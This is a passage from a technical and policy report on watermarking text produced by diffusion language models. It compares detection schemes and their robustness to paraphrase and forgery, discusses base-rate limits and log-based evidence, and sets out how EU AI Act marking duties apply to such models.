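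Arabi and colleagues also found a simpler weakness in the published code for dgMARK, the scheme that influences the order of writing. Its detector gives the same result whatever key the user sets, because the key cancels out of the calculation. The detector therefore only counts tokens with even numbers in the vocabulary, which anyone can do.

### Conflicting tests of earlier schemes

Arabi and colleagues also ran the published code of two rival schemes on LLaDA and found far lower detection rates than the developers had reported. *DenMark*, which tested the same schemes in the same month, found rates close to the developers' own. All figures are for unedited text at 1% false positives:

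| Scheme | Developers' test | Arabi and colleagues | *DenMark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 99% | 19–64% | 95–99.8% |
| dgMARK | 92–100% | 41–84% | 98–100% |

Text length explains much of the gap for the first scheme. Arabi and colleagues used 128-token texts, while the LLaDA texts in the developers' test averaged 275 tokens. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so the best result, 64%, would rise to about 95% at 275 tokens. The 19% result, from a weak bias of 2, would rise only to about 42%.

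Text length explains less of the difference for dgMARK. When the model always chose the most likely token, Arabi and colleagues detected 41% of texts, which would rise to roughly 62% at 200 tokens. Hong and No reported 92%, using a later version of LLaDA. Arabi and colleagues left out dgMARK's optional one-step lookahead, but Hong and No also reached 92% without it.

Results for the fixed green list also conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues found that their scheme detected more texts than the fixed list at equal perplexity, but in the re-test the two performed about the same. Their scheme caught 64% of texts with perplexity about 14% above that of unmarked text, while the fixed list caught 58% with an increase of about 10% and 83% with an increase of about 20%. Every group in these comparisons was promoting its own scheme. The safest conclusion is that the earlier schemes work well on a few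 hundred tokens at suitable settings, but that their detection rates can be much lower on short texts.

### Marking the meaning

A paraphrase replaces many tokens at once, so it can easily remove marks tied to particular tokens. *DenMark* instead ties the mark to the meaning of a passage. It uses a sentence encoder, a network that maps passages with similar meanings to similar vectors. "Heavy snow blocked the road" and "A snowstorm closed the street" should get similar vectors even though they share almost no words.

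The software divides the answer into regions with a fixed number of tokens. For each region, the key supplies several random directions and picks one side of each. The region's score is high if its vector lies towards the chosen sides. An autoregressive model can write several complete sentences and keep the one with the best score, but a diffusion model works on many unfinished sentences at once. DenMark therefore estimates how each region will turn out:

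1. The software draws several candidate updates, each of which fills a few masked positions in the region.
2. For each candidate, it fills the region's remaining masks temporarily, usually more than once.
3. It scores these trial versions and averages the results for each candidate.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest average and throws the trial versions away.

Rewriting changes sentence lengths, which moves the boundaries between regions. The detector tries several region sizes and multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of sizes to account for the extra chances of a false positive. Each p-value is essentially the share of unmarked sample texts that score at least as high as the text being tested. With five sizes and an overall false-positive limit of 1%, the smallest p-value must be 0.2% or less, so the provider needs at least 499 unmarked texts of similar length.

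The experiments used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the marked texts. On LLaDA, the detection rates at 1% false positives ranged as follows over three sets of prompts:

| Scheme | Unedited | Rewritten sentence by sentence | Expanded | Whole text paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenMark | 96–100% | 80–86% | 68–82% | 74–79% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 95–99.8% | 14–26% | 7–18% | 12–29% |
| dgMARK | 98–100% | 42–51% | 15–30% | 36–39% |
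| PatternMark | 99–100% | 36–43% | 19–39% | 24–35% |
| UMR | 99–100% | 29–56% | 24–42% | 31–51% |

Averaged over four models and all the rewriting tests, DenMark had a detection rate of 80%, compared with 44% for the best rival, dgMARK. Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme did worse in these tests than its developers' own tests with edited text might suggest, since most of those edits were milder.

DenMark's advantage comes with much slower generation. It took 0.64 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for unmarked text and 0.24 for dgMARK. A 200-token answer would take about two minutes, instead of 11 seconds without a watermark. The paper calls this acceptable for uses where robustness matters most, but the slowdown removes the main commercial reason to choose a diffusion model.

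### A limit on all watermarks

Better designs can make watermarks harder to remove, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to a tenth of the words.

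The proof assumes that the person trying to remove the mark can judge whether a changed text still answers the prompt as well as the original did. It also assumes there is a way to make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and can eventually lead from any good answer to any other. After enough such changes, the text is close to a random choice among the good answers and no longer depends on the key, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text.

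The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but no watermark can work in that case either. The result holds even if the key is secret and the detector knows the prompt.

The theorem covers diffusion models as well as autoregressive ones, because Zhang and colleagues define a model as anything that takes a prompt and produces an output with some randomness, regardless of the order in which it writes. It also covers watermarks carried by a text's meaning, because the final text has to be as good as the original but need not say the same thing. A student who wants to hide the source of an essay, for example, needs a version that would earn the same grade, even if it makes a different argument.

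It is less certain how far the assumptions hold in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed three kinds of mark from text by Llama 2, an autoregressive model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the context-hashed green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed one. GPT-4 rated the resulting texts less than 0.1 worse than the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, though these ratings covered only successful removals.

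In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with a larger model and human reviewers. Removal succeeded only 26% of the time, and only about 10% once the reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped. Part of the problem was that even the best automatic judge of quality was right only about 77% of the time. After hundreds of changes, language models still correctly identified which of two originals a text came from in all 4,555 tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes don't lead to a random good answer nearly as fast as the theorem requires. But the successful removals show that a text can lose its mark and remain recognisable.

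These findings reduce the practical threat but don't contradict the theorem. They cover only one general method, and an ordinary paraphrase removed most of the token-based marks in DenMark's tests. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, also expect progress in AI to favour removal, because better models are better judges of quality but don't make watermarks easier to embed. Arabi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that other groups have removed text watermarks by various means.

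Even weak watermarks can help developers keep machine-written text out of training data, and they make cheating or large-scale misinformation more laborious.

### Altered text that keeps its mark

Because the mark survives small edits, someone can change a few words of a genuine marked text to make it false or offensive, and the detector will still attribute it to the provider. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. In a text of 200 tokens with two tokens per check, replacing two tokens would lower a z-score of 11.4 only to about 11.2, but one of those replacements could change "safe" to "unsafe".

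Marks based on meaning may miss such a change. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) points out that standard sentence encoders often miss large shifts in meaning caused by small edits. One proposed remedy is to train the encoder to react to changes in meaning and ignore rewording that preserves it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, instead put two marks in the same text. Both use SynthID-Text's tournament sampling, with separate keys. The robust mark computes its random numbers from one preceding token, so an edit affects only its immediate surroundings. The fragile mark uses the entire text written so far, so a single edit spoils the numbers for everything after it. The 30 rounds of each tournament alternate between the two marks in a ratio that the provider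 can choose. The detector then gives one of three verdicts:

| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Intact |
| Present | Absent | Tampered |
| Absent | Not considered | No watermark |

In tests on two autoregressive models, the scheme flagged 89.5% to 100% of altered texts, at a 1% false-alarm rate on intact texts. Detectors that look for a drop in a single mark's score flagged at most 23.1% of them. The robust mark remained detectable in 79% to 92% of paraphrased texts, and perplexity was in the same range as for the other watermarks.

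An earlier scheme, Bileve, used a digital signature to reveal changes to a text. Feng and colleagues found that it rejected 91% of unaltered texts, because the signature covered the token numbers and the detector often split the same words into different tokens. Their own fragile mark avoids this problem by using the visible text, with invisible characters removed and lookalike letters standardised.

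The fragile mark is least sensitive to edits near the end of a text. If someone changes a word nine tenths of the way through, the first nine tenths still match, and a fragile z-score of 9.6 would drop only to about 8.7, so the detector could still call the text intact. Feng and colleagues suggest checking the final stretch separately, but they have not tested this. If a forger learned only the robust mark, the detector would label the forged text "tampered", which wrongly implies that the provider's model wrote an original version.

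The design would need major changes for a diffusion model. If the model fills one position at a time in random order, then when it reaches position j, all the earlier text is in place with probability 1/j. In an answer of 200 tokens, an average of about six tokens would have the complete preceding text that the fragile mark needs. If the model writes in blocks, the software could instead compute the fragile mark from the finished blocks and the token's position. An edit would then disturb the mark in every later block, but a change in the last block would leave most of the fragile mark intact. With DiffusionGemma's blocks of 256 tokens, many short answers would fit in a single block and have no earlier text to protect.

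## What can a watermark contribute to detecting misuse?

A watermark can give an investigator good evidence that a particular provider's model helped write a text, but it can't show who used the model or whether they did anything wrong. A text without the watermark may come from another company's model, or from a copy of the same model that someone runs without the watermarking software. This limitation matters a great deal for diffusion models because anyone can download LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma.

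### What a positive result proves

Anthropic says its watermark detector estimates how likely it is that Claude took part in writing a text, but can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that people may change marked text, take extracts from it or combine it with other material. Claude writes autoregressively, but these limits apply to any mark in the choice of words.

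Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could add an AI watermark to their own press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is real for translations but much smaller for a light clean-up, as it is for proofreading.

A negative result is even weaker evidence. The text may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it. It may also come from a model with a different key, so an investigator who wants to know whether any AI was involved would have to ask every provider. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* therefore describes Anthropic's policy as narrower than the press coverage suggested.

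The commercial uses of diffusion models make misuse even harder to detect. Customers buy these models mainly for fast coding, search and voice services, and code and small edits leave little choice of words for a watermark to use. Investigators could in principle test a transcript of a fraudulent phone call, but spoken turns are short, and every transcription error would break token pairs that most of the newer watermarks depend on.

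### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose that a detector catches 99% of a model's texts and wrongly flags 1% of all others, which is about what the best diffusion watermarks achieve in their developers' tests. An investigator runs it on 100,000 texts. The value of a flag then depends on how many of the texts came from the model:

| Share from the model | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
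|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 980 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a text came from the model by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.99/0.01 = 99. In the last row, a flag raises those odds from 1:999 to 99:999.

The same detector can therefore be useful for checking one suspicious text and nearly useless for searching a large collection. If other evidence suggests a 50% chance that a text came from the model, a flag raises the probability to 99%. But the investigator needs a sound basis for the 50% estimate, which the watermark can't provide.

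For 99% of flags to be correct in the last row, the detector could wrongly flag only one of the 99,900 other texts, or about one in 100,000. If 2% of texts came from the model, it could wrongly flag about one in 5,000 of the others. Papers on diffusion watermarks usually report detection at a false positive rate of one in 100, or occasionally one in 200.

The acceptable error also depends on how the detection result is used. Phan and colleagues point out that an internal flag, a content label, an enforcement action and a legal attribution need different standards of evidence. Many false flags are tolerable when a provider uses them only to decide which texts its staff should read, but not when a university uses them to discipline students.

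### How much text a stricter test needs

A stricter threshold requires more text, though less than one might expect. Take an ordinary green-list test with a green share of γ = 0.25, and let g be the share of green tokens in watermarked text. To catch 99% of watermarked texts, the detector needs roughly

T = [(a√(γ(1 − γ)) + 2.33√(g(1 − g))) / (g − γ)]²

tokens, where a is the z-score threshold. It is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 4.26 for one in 100,000. This gives the following lengths:

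| Green tokens in watermarked text | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 tokens | 50 | 75 |
| 45% | 120 | 155 | 225 |
| 35% | 450 | 600 | 875 |
| 30% | 1,700 | 2,300 | 3,400 |

Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to one in 100,000 only about doubles the length of text needed to detect a watermark. The length grows far more when the model has little choice of tokens, because the watermark then produces a smaller surplus of green ones. Cutting that surplus from 20 percentage points to 10 nearly quadruples the length, and cutting it to 5 multiplies it by about 15. A long essay from a diffusion model could meet a strict standard, while a short program or a corrected paragraph probably couldn't meet even a loose one.

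Gloaguen and colleagues detected 99% of watermarked LLaDA answers, which averaged 275 tokens. If that is about the minimum length for such a result, the same calculation suggests that a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would require around 530 tokens. Real texts differ in how much choice of words they leave the model, so the few per cent with the weakest watermark signal would need to be considerably longer.

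The calculation also assumes that the detector's stated error rate is its true one. To be 95% sure from testing alone that the rate is below one in 100,000, a provider would have to run the detector on about 300,000 independent unmarked texts without a false flag. Gloaguen and colleagues used 10,000 for each key, which can only confirm rates down to about one in 3,000. For lower rates, the provider has to trust the statistical model.

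That trust is more reasonable for some marks than for others. With an unlucky key, the fixed green list can have a false-positive rate far above the nominal 1%, but when the list depended on the two preceding tokens, the worst of 100 keys flagged only 1.1% of unmarked texts. A provider that expects its results to serve as evidence therefore has good reason to avoid the fixed green list, which is also easy to forge.

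### Many short texts from one source

Investigators of spam or influence campaigns often have hundreds of short posts rather than one long document. Phan and colleagues distinguish testing single items from testing collections, where weak signals from many items can add up.

Suppose an account has published 50 posts of 40 tokens each, and 35% of the tokens are green instead of the 25% expected without a watermark. A single post has an expected z-score of about 1.5, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would miss about four out of five posts. Together the posts contain 2,000 tokens, and the expected z-score is 10.3. Even if the model wrote only half of the posts, the expected z-score would be about 5.2.

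Adding up scores from several posts works only if the evidence is independent. If 50 posts all repeat one slogan that happens to contain many green tokens, the detector must count the slogan only once. The investigator must also choose the posts for a reason unrelated to their scores, such as a shared account or payment method. Someone who tests 10,000 posts and adds up the 50 highest scores will get a high total even if people wrote every post.

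Watermarks may be more useful for detecting misuse across many texts than for judging single texts. However, the papers on diffusion watermarks concentrate on single texts, so it is not yet clear how well the signals add up across, say, 50 short posts, each generated in a few passes.

### Models that people run themselves

All of this assumes that the person misusing the model runs the provider's sampling software. Nearly all the diffusion watermarks act when that software chooses a token or a position. Someone who downloads DiffusionGemma can run it with a sampler that has no watermark, without needing to attack the mark or even know about it. *MarkTune* (2025) makes this point about open-weight models in general, and it also applies to a hosted model whose weights someone has stolen.

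A developer could instead put the mark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes several ways to do this. In one, the developer trains a model on text from a watermarked model until its own text carries the watermark, so the original detector works on both. Other methods edit the weights directly. One of these adds its signal through a bias layer at the end of the network. Current open models don't have this layer, so a user could remove the mark by switching the layer off.

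#### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (2025) adds random noise to a model's existing weights. This noise is harder to find than an extra layer and doesn't slow down generation. The method relies on language models tolerating small changes to their weights, and its test's false-positive rate is valid under very weak assumptions.

GaussMark appears to be the only mark of this kind that researchers have tried on a diffusion language model, and Gloaguen and colleagues' adaptation for LLaDA was weak and required a lot of computation. Part of the difficulty is that the test needs the probability of the whole text. An autoregressive model computes this in one pass, but a masked diffusion model has to estimate it from many mask patterns.

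*MarkTune* strengthens GaussMark by training the model further. The developer rewards the model for text that scores highly on the GaussMark test while trying to preserve the text's quality. On two open-weight models, its detection rates came close to those of strong sampling-based marks. A diffusion version would have to run the compute-intensive test on every training example, unless someone finds a substitute that needs less compute.

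#### WoE

Some large models are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, hide a mark in a handful of these experts:

1. A secret seed selects a fixed green list and a few experts in the later layers. In one Qwen model, the seed picks three out of 1,020 candidates.
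2. The developer trains only those experts to favour green tokens, and merges the change into the weights.
3. To test a text, the developer runs it through the marked model and notes where the router picks the secret experts.
4. The detector checks whether the tokens that follow are green more often than the unmarked model would predict.

Across eight models, the detection rate averaged 92.5% at a 1% false positive rate. The mark lowered accuracy on standard tests by 0.4% on average and raised perplexity by 14%. After 1,000 steps of further training meant to weaken the mark, 60% to 66% of texts remained detectable. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained a smaller model of a different kind on the marked model's output, the detection rate was 79% to 81%.

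These results are good for a watermark that has to survive tampering by an opponent, but a 1% false positive rate is again too high for a search. If one text in 1,000 came from the model, about 92% of the flagged texts would be false positives.

The method is also designed for autoregressive models, where the router's choice depends on the preceding tokens, which remain in the finished text. A diffusion model's router chooses experts while much of the text still consists of masks or random tokens. The finished text doesn't contain those intermediate states, so the detector couldn't reliably reconstruct where the secret experts acted. DiffusionGemma would be a natural model for an experiment because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which is the sparse structure that WoE exploits.

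A developer who wants this protection has to add the mark before the model's first release, because people who have an unmarked copy can keep using it. Google has already published DiffusionGemma's weights, so marking later versions would not affect copies of the original file. WoE's threat model also assumes that the opponent has never had the unmarked version.

### Post-hoc detectors on diffusion text

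Post-hoc detectors don't need the provider's cooperation, so they are the obvious fallback for open models. Many look for low perplexity and unusually similar sentences, which are typical of text from autoregressive models. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, Tarım and Onan (2025) examined whether text from diffusion models has the same traits.

They took 500 abstracts of scientific papers. LLaMA, an autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters, and LLaDA each rephrased the abstracts and also wrote new ones from the titles alone. Tarım and Onan then measured perplexity with the older model GPT-2, and the variation in sentence length relative to the average:

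| Measure | Human | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, rephrased | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Perplexity, newly written | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| Sentence variation, rephrased | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Sentence variation, newly written | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.184 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text closely resembles human writing and that existing detectors will often miss it. Their figures support this only for the perplexity of rephrased text. When LLaDA wrote from a title, its text was more predictable than LLaMA's and its sentences were more uniform, so a detector based on these two measures should catch it more easily. Its sentence variation, at 0.184, is further from the human level than LLaMA's, but Tarım and Onan describe it as closer and call the output "doubly stealthy" for that reason.

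The perplexity of LLaDA's rephrased abstracts may look human simply because LLaDA kept much more of the original human wording than LLaMA did. Both models also ran at temperature zero, where LLaMA's text is especially predictable. The paper mentions preliminary experiments in which detectors missed more diffusion text, but the study itself measured style and ran no detectors.

Commercial detectors have improved since then. In a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai caught almost all plain AI text. They missed up to one text in five when the model imitated a particular author's style, and 24% to 29% when the imitated style was used for scientific writing.

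These results may not hold for diffusion models. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that a change in the kind of text was the main weakness of the detectors they compared. They also tested the detectors on text from models not used in training, but all of those models were autoregressive. No later test on diffusion text appears to have been published. Running current detectors on a few thousand texts from LLaDA, DiffusionGemma and Mercury would require few resources and resolve much of the uncertainty.

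Even a good result would have no calculable error rate. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) recommends treating such results as a reference rather than as decisive. They are most useful for choosing which texts to examine more closely.

### Logs and account monitoring

If the text came from a hosted service, the provider's records are usually better evidence than a watermark. A log can link a text to an account, a time and a prompt. It works as well for code and exact facts as for essays, regardless of the unmasking order.

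The prompt can matter as much as the text in detecting misuse. A criminal might request a convincing phishing email, but so might a company that wants to train its staff to recognise one. The two emails could be identical and carry the same watermark, while the prompts and the rest of each account's activity would look quite different. A provider that monitors accounts can also act before anything is published, for instance when one customer requests hundreds of product reviews from invented buyers.

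Searching logs requires the provider to keep them, which reduces every user's privacy, and an exact search fails after a small edit. Aaronson's objections to searching logs also still apply. Monitoring has the base-rate problem too, since very few customers are criminals. Neither logs nor monitoring helps when people run a model on their own computers.

Used together, watermarks and logs can make up for some of each other's faults. In the example with one marked text in 1,000, the watermark detector flags 1,098 of 100,000 texts. The provider could then search its logs for only those texts. If the logs are complete and nobody has edited the texts, the search will confirm the 99 correct flags and dismiss nearly all of the 999 false ones. Phan and colleagues similarly see watermarking as one component alongside metadata, signatures and access logs.

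So far, there is little evidence that text watermarks help in real investigations. Anthropic lets eligible law enforcement agencies, regulators, journalists and researchers use its detector, but its help page mentions no case in which the result exposed misuse. In the papers on diffusion watermarks, researchers test texts they generated themselves. Claude's mark is only a few months old, and providers may not publicise such cases, so the lack of reported cases doesn't prove that the marks are useless. But it does mean that the evidence for them comes from laboratory detection rates.

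### Who can run the test

Most people who come across a suspicious text can't test it for a watermark. Stellman (2026) makes this point about Claude's watermark in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview, and organisations have to apply for access.

This caution is reasonable because most watermarks use the same key to mark a text and to detect the mark, so anyone who holds the key can also forge watermarked text. Even if a detector keeps the key hidden, an attacker can change a few words at a time and retest the text until the detector no longer finds the mark.

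Secrecy also has drawbacks. Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *DHMARK* that outsiders then have to trust the provider's answer and may have to reveal the document they want to check. Revealing the document could be a serious obstacle for a journalist with a leaked file, and relying on the provider's answer is awkward in a dispute where the provider has something to lose.

DHMark is meant to let anyone test a text for the watermark. The provider signs a short record and publishes it. The software expands the record into many yes-or-no values. It assigns each candidate token a vote on one of these values, based on that token and the few before it, and favours tokens whose votes match the record. To check a text, anyone can recompute the votes from public information, take the majority for each value and compare the result with the signed records.

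In tests with 30 prompts per setting, the detector accepted every unedited text and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse. It accepted none of the texts in three control groups. These results are encouraging, but even zero errors in 90 texts would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 3%, which is far too high to justify public accusations.

Forgery is a larger problem, because if anyone can compute the votes, anyone can also write text that agrees with a published record. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and guarantee only that an outsider can't create evidence for a record the provider never signed. Someone could still blame the provider for a harmful text by writing it to agree with a signed record. Copying a long marked passage into another document has a similar effect.

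DHMark would also need changes for diffusion models, because each vote depends on preceding tokens that may not have been generated yet. PVMark, which Fu and colleagues also describe, looks easier to adapt. The provider keeps its key and its ordinary detector, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the test correctly. The proof doesn't reveal the key. The schemes of Gloaguen and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues use an ordinary green-list test, so the same kind of proof should work for them. It would stop a provider from lying about a result, but outsiders would still depend on the provider to run the test.

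### Marks that identify users

Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. A multi-bit watermark could carry an account number, which would let the provider trace a text without searching its logs. Such a watermark would help investigators much more than Anthropic's does, but it would also be much more dangerous for everyone else.

An account number in every answer's watermark would make ordinary writing traceable to the account that produced it. People use language models to polish anonymous complaints, leaks to journalists and posts about their health. Anyone who could read the mark could link these texts without knowing whose account it was, and one signed letter from the same account would be enough to identify the person. A court or government could also order the provider to name the account holder.

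Errors are also more harmful, because a wrong account number implicates a person, whereas a wrong yes-or-no result implicates a company's model. Suppose a mark uses 20 bits to identify one of a million accounts, and the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time. It then reads the whole number correctly only 82% of the time. Since almost every 20-bit number belongs to somebody, most of the remaining 18% would point to an innocent customer. Extra check bits can expose most of these errors, but they require more text, and code and short edits have little to spare.

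A provider could reduce the risk by marking only the model and its version, so that all users share the same mark. It could also give each answer a random number and keep the link to the account in a separate file that it deletes after a fixed time. Without that file, no one could tell from the marks that two texts came from the same person. Numbering a billion answers would take 30 bits instead of 20, though, and the file would be as sensitive as the logs it was meant to replace until the provider deleted it.

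## What do marking laws require, and do they fit diffusion models?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that offer text generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as machine-made. The rule applies whatever order a model writes in, so it covers both diffusion and autoregressive models. Providers of diffusion models could probably comply today for long prose. Much of their current business, especially computer code, falls outside the rule.

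### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

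A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, free or for payment. The duty also binds companies outside the EU if they offer the system there or if people there use its output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU does not by itself trigger the duty. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

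Under Article 50(4), organisations that use an AI system in their work must tell readers when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This separate duty concerns visible labels, so it is the same whether or not the text comes from a diffusion model.

A provider that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

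Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) granted this extension as part of a package of amendments, published in the EU's official journal nine days before the duty began. The extension has ended, so the same rule now applies to old and new systems. Providers do not have to retroactively mark text generated before 2 August.

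### Which diffusion output the duty covers

The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), a first draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act, asked for technical advice on two unsolved problems, software code and very short texts. The final guidelines exclude source code, including comments that form an integral part of it, as well as single words, captions and other short sequences.

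Applied to typical uses of diffusion models, the guidelines give these results:

| Output | Must the provider mark it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | No | Source code is out of scope |
| Search queries that one program writes for another | No | No person sees them |
| A search summary shown to a user | Yes | It is new text for people to read |
| Grammar corrections | No | Standard editing is exempt |
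| A translation | No | The Commission treats it as a minor alteration |
| A paraphrase that changes style and structure | Yes | The change is substantial |
| A new paragraph in a person's article | Yes | Texts of mixed origin count |

Telephone agents are a less obvious case. The text that a diffusion model sends to a speech synthesiser appears to need no mark, because it passes from one machine to another, but the audio that the caller hears does need one. The Commission allows an exception for live output that nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and people know that they are hearing AI.

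The main uses of Inception's earlier Mercury models were coding, search and voice, so the duty covers only part of what those models write. It more clearly covers customer support and tutoring, two early uses of Mercury 3.

The exclusion of code suits the technology, because code allows little of the choice between tokens that watermarking needs. The exemption for translations is harder to defend. Translating a marked text replaces its tokens, which removes most token-based marks, and the translation tool's provider doesn't have to add a new one. Someone could generate an essay in English, translate it into French and have unmarked text without any company breaking the rule. Paraphrasing services, however, must mark their output, so a paraphrase by a compliant service replaces one provider's mark with another's.

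### What counts as technically feasible

The Commission considers a measure feasible if a provider can carry it out with currently available technology "within the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". Providers don't have to use a technique that is still undeveloped or that they can't get on the market. But the test is objective, so they can't use their own lack of money or staff as an excuse. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. Providers have to keep up as it advances.

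Under this wording, a diffusion provider could argue that its architecture rules out SynthID-Text, the best-established text watermark, because the four preceding tokens it relies on are often missing. The provider could also argue that the marks designed for diffusion models are still experimental. Most date from 2025 or 2026, and independent tests of some have given conflicting results.

Both arguments have some force, but neither justifies leaving ordinary prose unmarked. The fixed green list has been public since 2023 and is easy to detect whatever order the model writes in. Its effects on quality and its uneven false-positive rate are good reasons to choose a different method, but they don't make marking impossible. Some diffusion models can also write from left to right, which lets an ordinary watermark work. Feasibility is a much better defence when a mark fails after heavy paraphrasing,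 because nearly every text watermark does.

### Open weights and rented models

Article 50 applies to AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to models. The Commission treats a freely licensed model as a component if it isn't a working AI system on its own. On that reading, publishing DiffusionGemma's weights doesn't oblige Google to mark text, but a company that builds a public chatbot on them has to mark its answers. A download that included a ready-made chat program might count as a system.

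The Commission encourages developers of such models to build in marking anyway, to help the companies that use them. This is difficult for diffusion models, since GaussMark, which puts its mark in the weights, was weak on LLaDA. Developers could more realistically publish a watermarking sampler with the weights and turn it on by default. People who want unmarked text would turn it off, but honest businesses would have less to build.

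Companies that rent a model through an interface can't add most of the diffusion watermarks themselves, because they don't control how the model draws its tokens. A firm that builds a tutoring service on Mercury is the provider of that service. It may rely on a mark that the model's supplier adds, but it remains responsible for the result. If the supplier doesn't mark the text, the firm has to do so afterwards, for example by having another model rewrite the answer.

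### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the general duty into specific measures. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026.

The requirements for text depend on its form and length. A PDF, Word or HTML file can hold metadata, so signatories must use two layers: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so the watermark is enough. Texts shorter than 200 tokens don't need a watermark. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these are not enough on their own.

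Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 tokens because they judged that current techniques can mark texts of that length with at least basic reliability. They expect the figure to fall. With diffusion models, their judgement is right for purpose-built marks such as DMark but not for a simple adaptation of the green list.

At stricter thresholds, detecting a mark can take far more than 200 tokens when the model has little choice of words. The code therefore requires marks in many texts where a cautious detector would miss them. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that detection will be less reliable for shorter texts. They set no maximum error rate, but ask signatories to measure errors across texts of different length, subject and style.

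#### Detectors

Each signatory must provide a free detector for its own marks, as a published specification, a program or an online service. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very many requests if the detector is expensive to run.

Only the online service makes sense for a green-list mark, because a published program or specification would reveal the key. Providers may also restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because a weak result could mislead the public. Bontcheva and colleagues intend this restriction to last only until better detectors exist.

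The detection service must also delete a submitted text as soon as the test is over, which reduces the risk for a journalist with a leaked document, and it must offer the result as a signed file. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older text, so a provider that changes its key regularly will have to keep testing against its old keys.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can use a standard way of sending a text to the right detector, run a shared detector, or add a signpost, a publicly readable mark that identifies which detector to use. A signpost is awkward for plain text because it would compete with the watermark for the few positions where the model has a real choice, and anyone who can read it could probably also imitate it.

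#### Editing and forgery

The changes that a mark should survive include replaced words, letters swapped for lookalikes, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by scanning. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying, and against changes that misrepresent where a text came from.

No published diffusion watermark does all of this well. Paraphrasing removes most of the token-based marks, and DenMark, which resists it better, is very slow. Signatories can meet the requirements with all their marks combined, which helps with an image that carries both metadata and a watermark, but not with plain text, which has only the watermark.

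The requirement applies only as far as it is feasible and in line with the state of the art. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities. These allowances make the code achievable, but they also mean that two providers could comply with marks of very different strength.

#### Does the code assume left-to-right writing?

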